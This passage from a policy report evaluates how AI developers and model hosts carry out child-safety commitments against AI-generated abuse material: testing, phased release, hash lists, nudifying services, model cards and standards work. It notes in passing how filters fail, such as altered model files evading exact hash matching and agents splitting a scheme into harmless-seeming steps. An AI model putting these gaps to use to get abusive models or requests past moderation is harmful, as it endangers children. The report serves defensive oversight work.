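Category 1 is also much harder to establish than category 2. One abusive output proves that a model can produce such material, but after any number of harmless outputs, another prompt might still succeed. Thorn offers hosts a collection of prompts and settings known to produce AIG-CSAM with particular models, and warns that passing this test does not guarantee safety. Legal limits on testing also make a thorough search harder. The categories do not cover text models, so hosts have no equivalent scale for a chatbot that gives advice on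 grooming.

### Assessing and releasing a company's own models

A company that builds its own models can test them repeatedly and delay their release. Anthropic reported assessing every newly hosted model for child-safety risks. It typically gives a new model to employees first, then to selected customers, then to everyone. Google follows a similar sequence and also phases releases by country and language. It requires additional testing before it opens a product to users under 18.

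Phased release can help a company find problems while few people have access, but only if the company looks for abuse during that time. Mistral AI typically starts with 5 percent of users and raises the share to 100 percent once its measurements look normal. The company says these measurements track live performance, which may not reveal a small number of abusive requests. Selected customers and trusted testers are also unlikely to behave like offenders. This is one reason Thorn recommends external stress-testers as well as small groups of ordinary users.

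Phased release can't replace assessment. Metaphysic used phased release for all its models but had not tested any of them for their ability to produce CSAM or CSEM before hosting. Its risk was lower than most because only its own employees could use the models and people reviewed every output. Mistral AI had assessed all its newly hosted models for CSEM but had not confirmed what safeguards its outside supplier of image generation used. A company's tests of its own models can therefore leave out a model that its customers use.

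Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the image-model developer to phased release "when risks are unknown", a narrower promise than Thorn recommends. The company also says it will assess models before hosting them, working with law enforcement agencies where possible so that the tests are legal.

The case for specific tests extends beyond abusive imagery. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* recommends child-specific assessments before AI systems are used in schools, youth transport and other high-stakes settings, and monitoring afterwards. It argues that general benchmarks do not anticipate how a system can fail in a particular setting.

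### Why third-party hosting is harder

Civitai did not build the models on its platform, and it had hosted new uploads without first assessing whether they could produce abusive material. Its automated review examined a model's metadata, tags, file names and sample images for signs of minors. These checks can find a model whose uploader advertises its purpose, but an abusive model with an innocuous name and harmless samples could pass.

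During the first year, Civitai removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce AIG-CSAM or CSEM, and restored 15 of them with safeguards. For models that it runs on its own servers, it uses small add-ons designed to suppress particular concepts. It had applied these to one series of models and was testing wider use that would include downloadable models. Civitai had not assessed its existing collection, so the number of models still on the platform that can produce such material is unknown.

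Civitai cited the volume and variety of uploads and the lack of an automated test as obstacles to testing models. It had experimented with running fixed prompts through models on dedicated hardware and scanning the results, but said it lacked the computing capacity to do this for every model. It planned a trial system for later in 2025. In a September 2025 presentation, Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff listed similar obstacles: no scalable method, no standard test data, legal uncertainty about testing image and video models, and a reliance on prompting, which limits a test to the prompts the tester thinks of.

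These obstacles explain why Civitai did not test every model, but not why it had no substitute for testing. Thorn recommends that hosts that cannot test models directly require uploaders to answer child-safety questions, then use the answers to decide whether to accept the model. Civitai had not done this, although it takes staff time and no large computing cluster. Portnoff and Simpson add that a host could refuse models whose developers give vague or apparently false answers about how they cleaned their data.

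In its 2025 summary, Thorn calls hosting and search "untapped chokepoints" because model hubs do not consistently evaluate uploads. The argument is persuasive about access, since a hub serves thousands of developers and users, and one decision there can remove a harmful model from view for all of them. Removal cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, and determined offenders can exchange files elsewhere. But a casual user who has to search private networks for a model may never find it.

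### New guidance for hosts in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face changed its terms after pressure from Australia's regulator, and British guidance has since addressed hosts more generally. In December 2025, Thorn and AISI published a protocol for developers and model-hosting services that builds on the Safety by Design principles and adds new practices (Thorn, 2025). For hosts, AISI highlights monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse.

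The protocol is voluntary. When a member of Parliament asked whether the government would make the protocol's recommendations mandatory for AI developers, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that AI-generated CSAM is already illegal in Britain and that the Online Safety Act requires services to find and remove it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Those duties concern abusive content, but a model file may be able to generate thousands of abusive images without containing any.

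In July 2026, Kale and colleagues still described enforcement at model hubs as uneven and stress-testing as less common on third-party platforms. Their sources for these claims are from 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show whether hosts improved after the protocol appeared.

### Informing the developers who build on a model

The third sub-principle concerns people who adapt someone else's model or build a product on it. They need to know which safeguards it has and which they must add. Companies promise to "endeavor" to provide this information, including a child-safety section that describes how they tried to prevent misuse. Because they promise only to try, a company that publishes nothing can still claim to have met the commitment.

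Thorn suggests nine questions for this section of the model card. Several cover whether the data contains CSAM or CSEM, what detection tools the developer used and, for open models, why the data combines images of adults and children, if it does. Others cover provenance, safety filters, stress-testing and safety assessments. A developer who answers no to the questions on provenance, filters or testing should explain why. The developer should also describe what the model can produce and state whether it can produce AIG-CSAM and CSEM.

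The card's usefulness depends on honest and well-informed answers. A developer who knowingly trained a model on CSAM is unlikely to admit it, and Thorn instructs anyone who finds such material to remove and report it, so a published card should never contain a "yes" to the question about CSAM in the training data. Someone who adapted another person's model may not know what was in the original data. Questions about methods are more useful because they require details that a host can check, such as the name of a detection tool or a link to test results.

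Civitai also warned that a card that truthfully lists missing safeguards could direct offenders to the models that are easiest to misuse, and it worried about burdening users who follow the rules. The host could instead collect detailed answers privately and publish only some of them, but outside developers would then learn less.

Anthropic reported adding a child-safety section to its model cards during the first year, and Metaphysic reported that every model and dataset had a card with the information Thorn suggested. Civitai and Mistral AI had not added a child-safety section. Mistral AI said it was waiting for the final details of the European Union's AI Act. Google publishes model cards and Meta offers a guide for developers who use its open models, but neither described a dedicated child-safety section in its survey answers. OpenAI mentioned only communicating closely with its own product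 team, which does not inform outside developers.

Companies can publish safety information without signing the commitments. Runway, which makes generative tools for creative work, is not a signatory, but *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes the company's approach as closely aligned with Thorn's principles. Unlike the signatories, Runway has not promised Thorn that it will report its progress.

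Four companies clearly reported whether they have a child-safety section in their model cards. Anthropic and Metaphysic have one, and both keep their models closed. Anthropic can monitor the use of its own services, and nobody outside Metaphysic can use its models. Civitai and Mistral AI, which lack the section, distribute models that people can download and change, so their users need a model card more.

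## Maintain: blocking harmful tools, research and keeping safeguards current

The Maintain stage deals with tools and images that are already in circulation. It extends beyond AI developers to search engines and social platforms, which can limit how many people find a harmful tool.

### Models built to produce abuse material

The first sub-principle commits companies to removing two kinds of tool from their platforms and search results. One is a model built specifically to produce AIG-CSAM, sometimes in the likeness of a particular child. The other is a service that "nudifies" photographs of clothed people, turning them into fake nudes.

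For the models, Thorn recommends hash matching. The host computes a cryptographic hash of each model file, a short string of characters that depends on every bit of the file, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abusive models. A match almost certainly means the two files are identical, so the host can remove the model without running it and risking the creation of illegal images. But changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, so the host cannot use the list to recognize an altered copy of an abusive model. Photograph matching often uses perceptual hashes instead, which stay similar when someone resizes a picture. Thorn maintains a list of model hashes that companies can request and warns that it covers only some abusive models.

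Civitai keeps its own list of hashes of models it has verified as abusive. It blocks future uploads of the same files and searches its existing collection every day for copies. In the first year, it removed 258 models optimized to produce AIG-CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload one, according to Portnoff and Simpson. The blocked uploads suggest that exact matching is useful despite its limits, because some people evidently upload unaltered copies. However, one persistent user could account for many of the attempts, and nobody knows how many altered copies got through. The list also depends on user reports, because that is how Civitai discovers the models.

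Invoke uses Thorn's list and rechecks the models on its hosted service whenever the list grows. It has never found a match. Offenders may be avoiding a service that monitors them, or they may be uploading altered or unlisted models. Invoke also built the check into its open-source version, but anyone who runs that version can edit the code.

Hash lists are more useful when companies pool them. Thorn's paper identified a shared, industry-wide collection as a future opportunity. Civitai described its list as internal, and unless it shares the hashes, other hosts have to find the same models themselves.

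### Reassessing models that hosts never tested

Hash matching does not address general-purpose models that can produce abuse material but were not built to. Many of these models went online without a child-safety assessment. Thorn recommends that hosts now assess them as they would new uploads, and withdraw any that need safeguards until they have them.

Old models matter because offenders keep using them. Portnoff and Simpson note that in November 2024, the base model most popular with offenders on the dark web was one that researchers had already confirmed could generate AIG-CSAM. Reassessing old models could at least stop hosts from supplying new copies.

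Neither Civitai nor Mistral AI had a process for doing this. Civitai's difficulty was the volume of uploads from outside developers. Mistral AI does not have this problem because it hosts only models it built itself. It said it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before settling its testing process.

### Services that "nudify" photographs

A nudifying service is usually a website or an app, so a host can't identify it by matching a model file. Thorn mainly recommends that search engines delist sites that offer these services or teach people how to nudify images. It rates delisting as a significant measure that a search engine can take on its own.

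Google's survey answer mostly describes measures against images rather than against nudifying services. Google removes pages containing CSAM from its search results and demotes sites with a high proportion of it. It has also made it easier for people to request the removal of fake explicit images of themselves, and it ranks such images lower. These measures may miss a nudifying service whose home page shows no illegal images. Google did not report removing such services.

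OpenAI came closer to meeting the commitment. ChatGPT's search function blocks pages that the IWF has confirmed contain CSAM. OpenAI also investigated nudifying sites and uses lists of allowed and disallowed sites to keep them out of search results. It gave no figures. A list of disallowed sites can block only sites OpenAI has already found. Mistral AI relies on an outside search provider, Brave, which scans for CSAM. Mistral did not mention nudifying services in its answer.

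Meta's main concern is advertising, which can introduce nudifying services to people who were not looking for them, including teenagers. Meta bans promoting these services. Its review covers an ad's images, text and targeting, and may include the page it links to. The review starts automatically before the ad runs and usually takes less than 24 hours. When Meta blocks web addresses, operators move to new ones, so Meta also looks for networks of accounts that work together. It has begun sharing information about nudifying apps through Lantern, a program in which technology companies warn each other about predatory accounts and behavior. Meta did not say how many ads it rejected or how many ran before it noticed them.

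Civitai bans any model, tool or workflow designed to nudify people. Moderators periodically search titles and descriptions for them, and the company removed 19 in the first year. Portnoff and Simpson found that Civitai still had no process for detecting them consistently. These searches are likely to miss tools that uploaders described in neutral terms, so the number remaining can't be inferred from the low number of removals.

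Invoke does not try to identify nudifying models. It said it cannot reliably distinguish a model built for this purpose from a general one that can also do it, because it doesn't see how the maker advertised the model. This is technically sound, since both models may edit a photograph in the same way and differ only in the maker's intention. But Invoke has some evidence of intention, because customers can enter a name and description for a model they upload. Many may leave these blank, so checking them would catch only careless users.

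Invoke watches for misuse instead of judging the model, which is reasonable in principle. But at the time it monitored prompts and not uploaded photographs or outputs, and a model built to remove clothing may need very little prompting. Portnoff and Simpson still recorded no gap for Invoke under this sub-principle.

The commitments also leave out several businesses that nudifying services depend on. Thorn's paper acknowledges that app stores, domain registrars and sellers of computing power have a role, but focuses on companies closer to the models. Search engines and advertising platforms can make a service harder to find, but they cannot shut it down or fine its operator, as Australia's regulator can seek to do.

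### Protecting photographs from alteration

The second sub-principle commits companies to investing in research, studying how people misuse their products and keeping their safeguards effective. Its main example of research is technology that protects photographs from AI alteration by making changes that people barely notice but that disrupt AI editing. Thorn's paper cites early work from 2023 and suggests that social platforms could eventually apply this protection by default whenever a minor uploads a photograph.

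This approach is attractive because it would not depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, so it could work even against a downloaded model with no filters. But it cannot protect photographs that are already online, and a change that disrupts one model may not disrupt the next. Thorn lists robustness as an open variable and treats default protection as something for the future.

None of the eight companies that answered the survey described working on this technology. The nearest example is Take It Down, a tool that Meta helped NCMEC develop. It helps teenagers stop nude images of themselves, including AI-generated ones, from spreading online, but only after the images exist. In its 2025 summary, Thorn was still asking for research on better ways to safeguard children's pictures.

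### Monitoring misuse and checking safeguards

Thorn also recommends monitoring public sources and dark-web discussions to learn how offenders evade detection and which models they use. This can reveal weaknesses that a company's own testers missed. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts have watched offenders discuss the quality of AI-generated material and how easily they can make it.

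OpenAI monitors the dark web and public platforms, while Invoke monitors public forums. Anthropic receives alerts from an outside company about general abuse of its platform, and its own staff monitor public forums. Google gave the clearest example of using the results when it commissioned reports on how offenders use or plan to use generative AI, then updated its test prompts accordingly. Metaphysic did no monitoring because nobody outside the company could use its models.

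Safeguards also need checking when a company's products change. Thorn's mitigation is for companies to make sure that existing measures still work for each new model release. The survey question was instead about how often companies check their safeguards, and the answers ranged from daily to quarterly. Frequent checks may not be thorough, and on a quarterly schedule a new model could run for weeks before anyone tests the old filters against it. OpenAI gave no interval but said that it tests its detectors' recall on relevant datasets, monitors their precision and updates them to cover new forms of abuse such as sexual extortion.

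### What counts as investment

The commitment to "invest" sets no amount, and the companies' answers to the survey have no common unit:

| Company | What it reported as investment | How often it checks safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | About 25% of development time and nearly 20% of payroll costs, spent on moderation tools | Quarterly |
| Invoke | $244,000 in research time and tools | Daily |
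| Metaphysic | Work on separating training data and assessing models; no amount | Monthly |
| Mistral AI | In-house detection tools and classifiers; no amount | Quarterly |
| Anthropic | Research on alignment, interpretability and harmful deployment; no amount | No interval given |
| Google | Shared detection tools, commissioned research and technical fellowships; no total | No interval given |
| Meta | Open-source detection tools and a project with NCMEC to detect more AIG-CSAM; no total | No interval given |
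| OpenAI | In-house detectors for images, video and text; no amount | "Regular", no interval given |

It is hard to judge Invoke's sum without knowing its total budget, or Civitai's percentages without knowing the amounts behind them. Civitai's figure also includes general moderation tools, which a site with so many uploads would need anyway. The larger companies may well have spent far more, and some of their work benefits others. Google says outside partners use its free detection tools to analyze billions of images and videos each month. Much of the research Anthropic listed is about AI safety in general, although the commitment is specifically about child sexual abuse.

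Portnoff and Simpson found no gap under this sub-principle for any of the four companies whose gaps they published. The commitment sets no minimum, so almost any relevant spending satisfies it.

### Finding abuse material on platforms

The third sub-principle covers abuse material on a company's platforms, whether or not AI produced it. For social platforms, this means the usual hash matching, classifiers, user reports and account bans. Google reported more than 5 million pieces of content to NCMEC in 2024 and took action against over 600,000 accounts. When Meta disables an account for a severe violation, it also disables the user's other accounts and restricts the device from creating new ones.

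Civitai found 91 instances of CSAM and 242 of AIG-CSAM on its site in the first year and reported all of them. The 91 are probably an undercount, because Civitai was not matching images against any outside list of known CSAM, a basic measure for which it was still seeking a license. Civitai also banned 21,842 accounts, but for violations of all kinds. Its search function displayed no warning when someone entered terms associated with child abuse.

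Services that let customers train a model on their own pictures may be the most useful place to look, since this is one way to make a model built for abuse. A company that checks the pictures before training can prevent such a model from being made. Civitai reported auditing every dataset that users uploaded for training, using automated tools and human review. It found 74 instances of CSAM, so some people attempt this even on a monitored service. Invoke had no CSAM detection for uploaded training data, and Mistral AI had no measures to stop customers from training its models to produce AIG-CSAM or CSEM.

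### Why reports should identify AI-generated content

NCMEC's reporting system lets a company label a file as AI-generated. Thorn rates use of this label as significant and calls it critical for the analysts who review reports. Like provenance, the label helps them set priorities, because an unlabeled synthetic image can lead investigators to search for a child who doesn't exist.

The label has the same main limit as provenance in that it does not show whether a real child is involved. In its 2025 summary, Thorn therefore asks companies to state whether content is AI-generated, AI-altered or unaltered, and to include the prompt and the model where they know them. An AI provider often has this information because it processed the request, but a social platform usually sees only the finished image and may have to guess.

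Civitai said it names the model, when known, in its reports and audits its labeling. Meta and Anthropic use the label when they can identify the content as AI-generated. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance that also runs Lantern, has produced a common template for these reports. Thorn's paper had listed such a template in 2024 as a future opportunity. No company published the share of its AI-related reports that carried the label.

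### What the prevalence figures count

The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026). Videos alone rose from about 13 to 3,443. If both years' totals include videos, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. Of the AI-generated videos, 65 percent fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43 percent of videos made without AI.

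These are counts of individual files. The IWF also publishes counts of "reports". The UK Government explains that each of these is a webpage, which may contain one abusive image or many, so one count can rise while the other falls. In NCMEC's case, a report comes from a company and can include several files. Google sent its 5 million pieces of content to NCMEC in just over a million reports.

None of these figures measures how much material exists. The IWF's total depends on where its analysts look. In a separate exercise cited by AISI, they found 3,512 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. Company totals depend on what the companies detect and how they classify it. Google said it reported hundreds of thousands of computer-generated or drawn images in 2024, a category that includes cartoons and ordinary image editing as well as AI output. The counts also leave out material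 that offenders generate at home and never share.

### Turning the commitments into standards

Thorn has been trying to formalize the 2024 text, mainly through P3462, a draft from IEEE SA, the standards body of the engineering association IEEE. IEEE SA describes it as a recommended practice for developing, deploying and maintaining generative models with safeguards against child sexual abuse, so it keeps the three stages. IEEE SA authorized the project in March 2024, a month before the companies' commitments became public. Michael Simpson of Thorn, who co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the annual report, chairs the working group.

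The working group voted in September 2025 to send the draft to ballot, the formal vote that precedes approval. In July 2026, IEEE SA's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed P3462 as a project. The decisions IEEE SA (2026) published for June, July and September include neither an approval nor a withdrawal. Even an approved version would be voluntary, because an IEEE recommended practice recommends actions rather than requiring them. It would still give outside auditors a stable text to check a company against.

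Thorn also contributed to two government-backed texts. It gave early feedback on NIST AI 100-4, a publication by the US standards agency on reducing the risks of synthetic content, including AIG-CSAM. It also helped shape the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. According to Thorn, the code treats CSAM as a systemic risk and requires documentation of training data. The code has more force than the others because it is tied to binding law.

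In April 2026 OpenAI, one of the signatories, published its own blueprint for strengthening child protection in the United States. According to CoinGeek's *OpenAI blueprint targets AI enabled child exploitation*, it includes new measures for the AI industry.

### The 2025 protocol and the gap on agents

*Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, a protocol that Thorn and AISI published in December 2025, is the most direct successor to the commitments. AISI presents it as a companion to Britain's new law on testing, with guidance on how companies should act on the results of authorized tests. The protocol also identifies unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting CSAM in training data and model outputs. Thorn's announcement did not list the protocol's new practices.

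Two months earlier, Thorn had said it was not yet seeing meaningful measures against the misuse of AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, or of models that write computer code. A successor might be expected to fill this gap. Offenders could use these agents and models to automate sexual extortion or build nudifying services. Mistral AI, which offers both kinds of product, had no policies or processes for either danger.

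The 2024 mitigations are poorly suited to AI agents and code generation. Most are designed to detect abusive content in a prompt, an image or a model file, but a request for help with an image-editing website may contain nothing sexual, and an agent could spread a scheme over many steps that each appear harmless. Under the closest existing measure, social platforms would prohibit their users from deceiving others with generative AI to harm children sexually. This measure is rated as incremental and does not require developers of agents to detect anything. The announcements of the new protocol by AISI and Thorn mention neither agents nor code generation.
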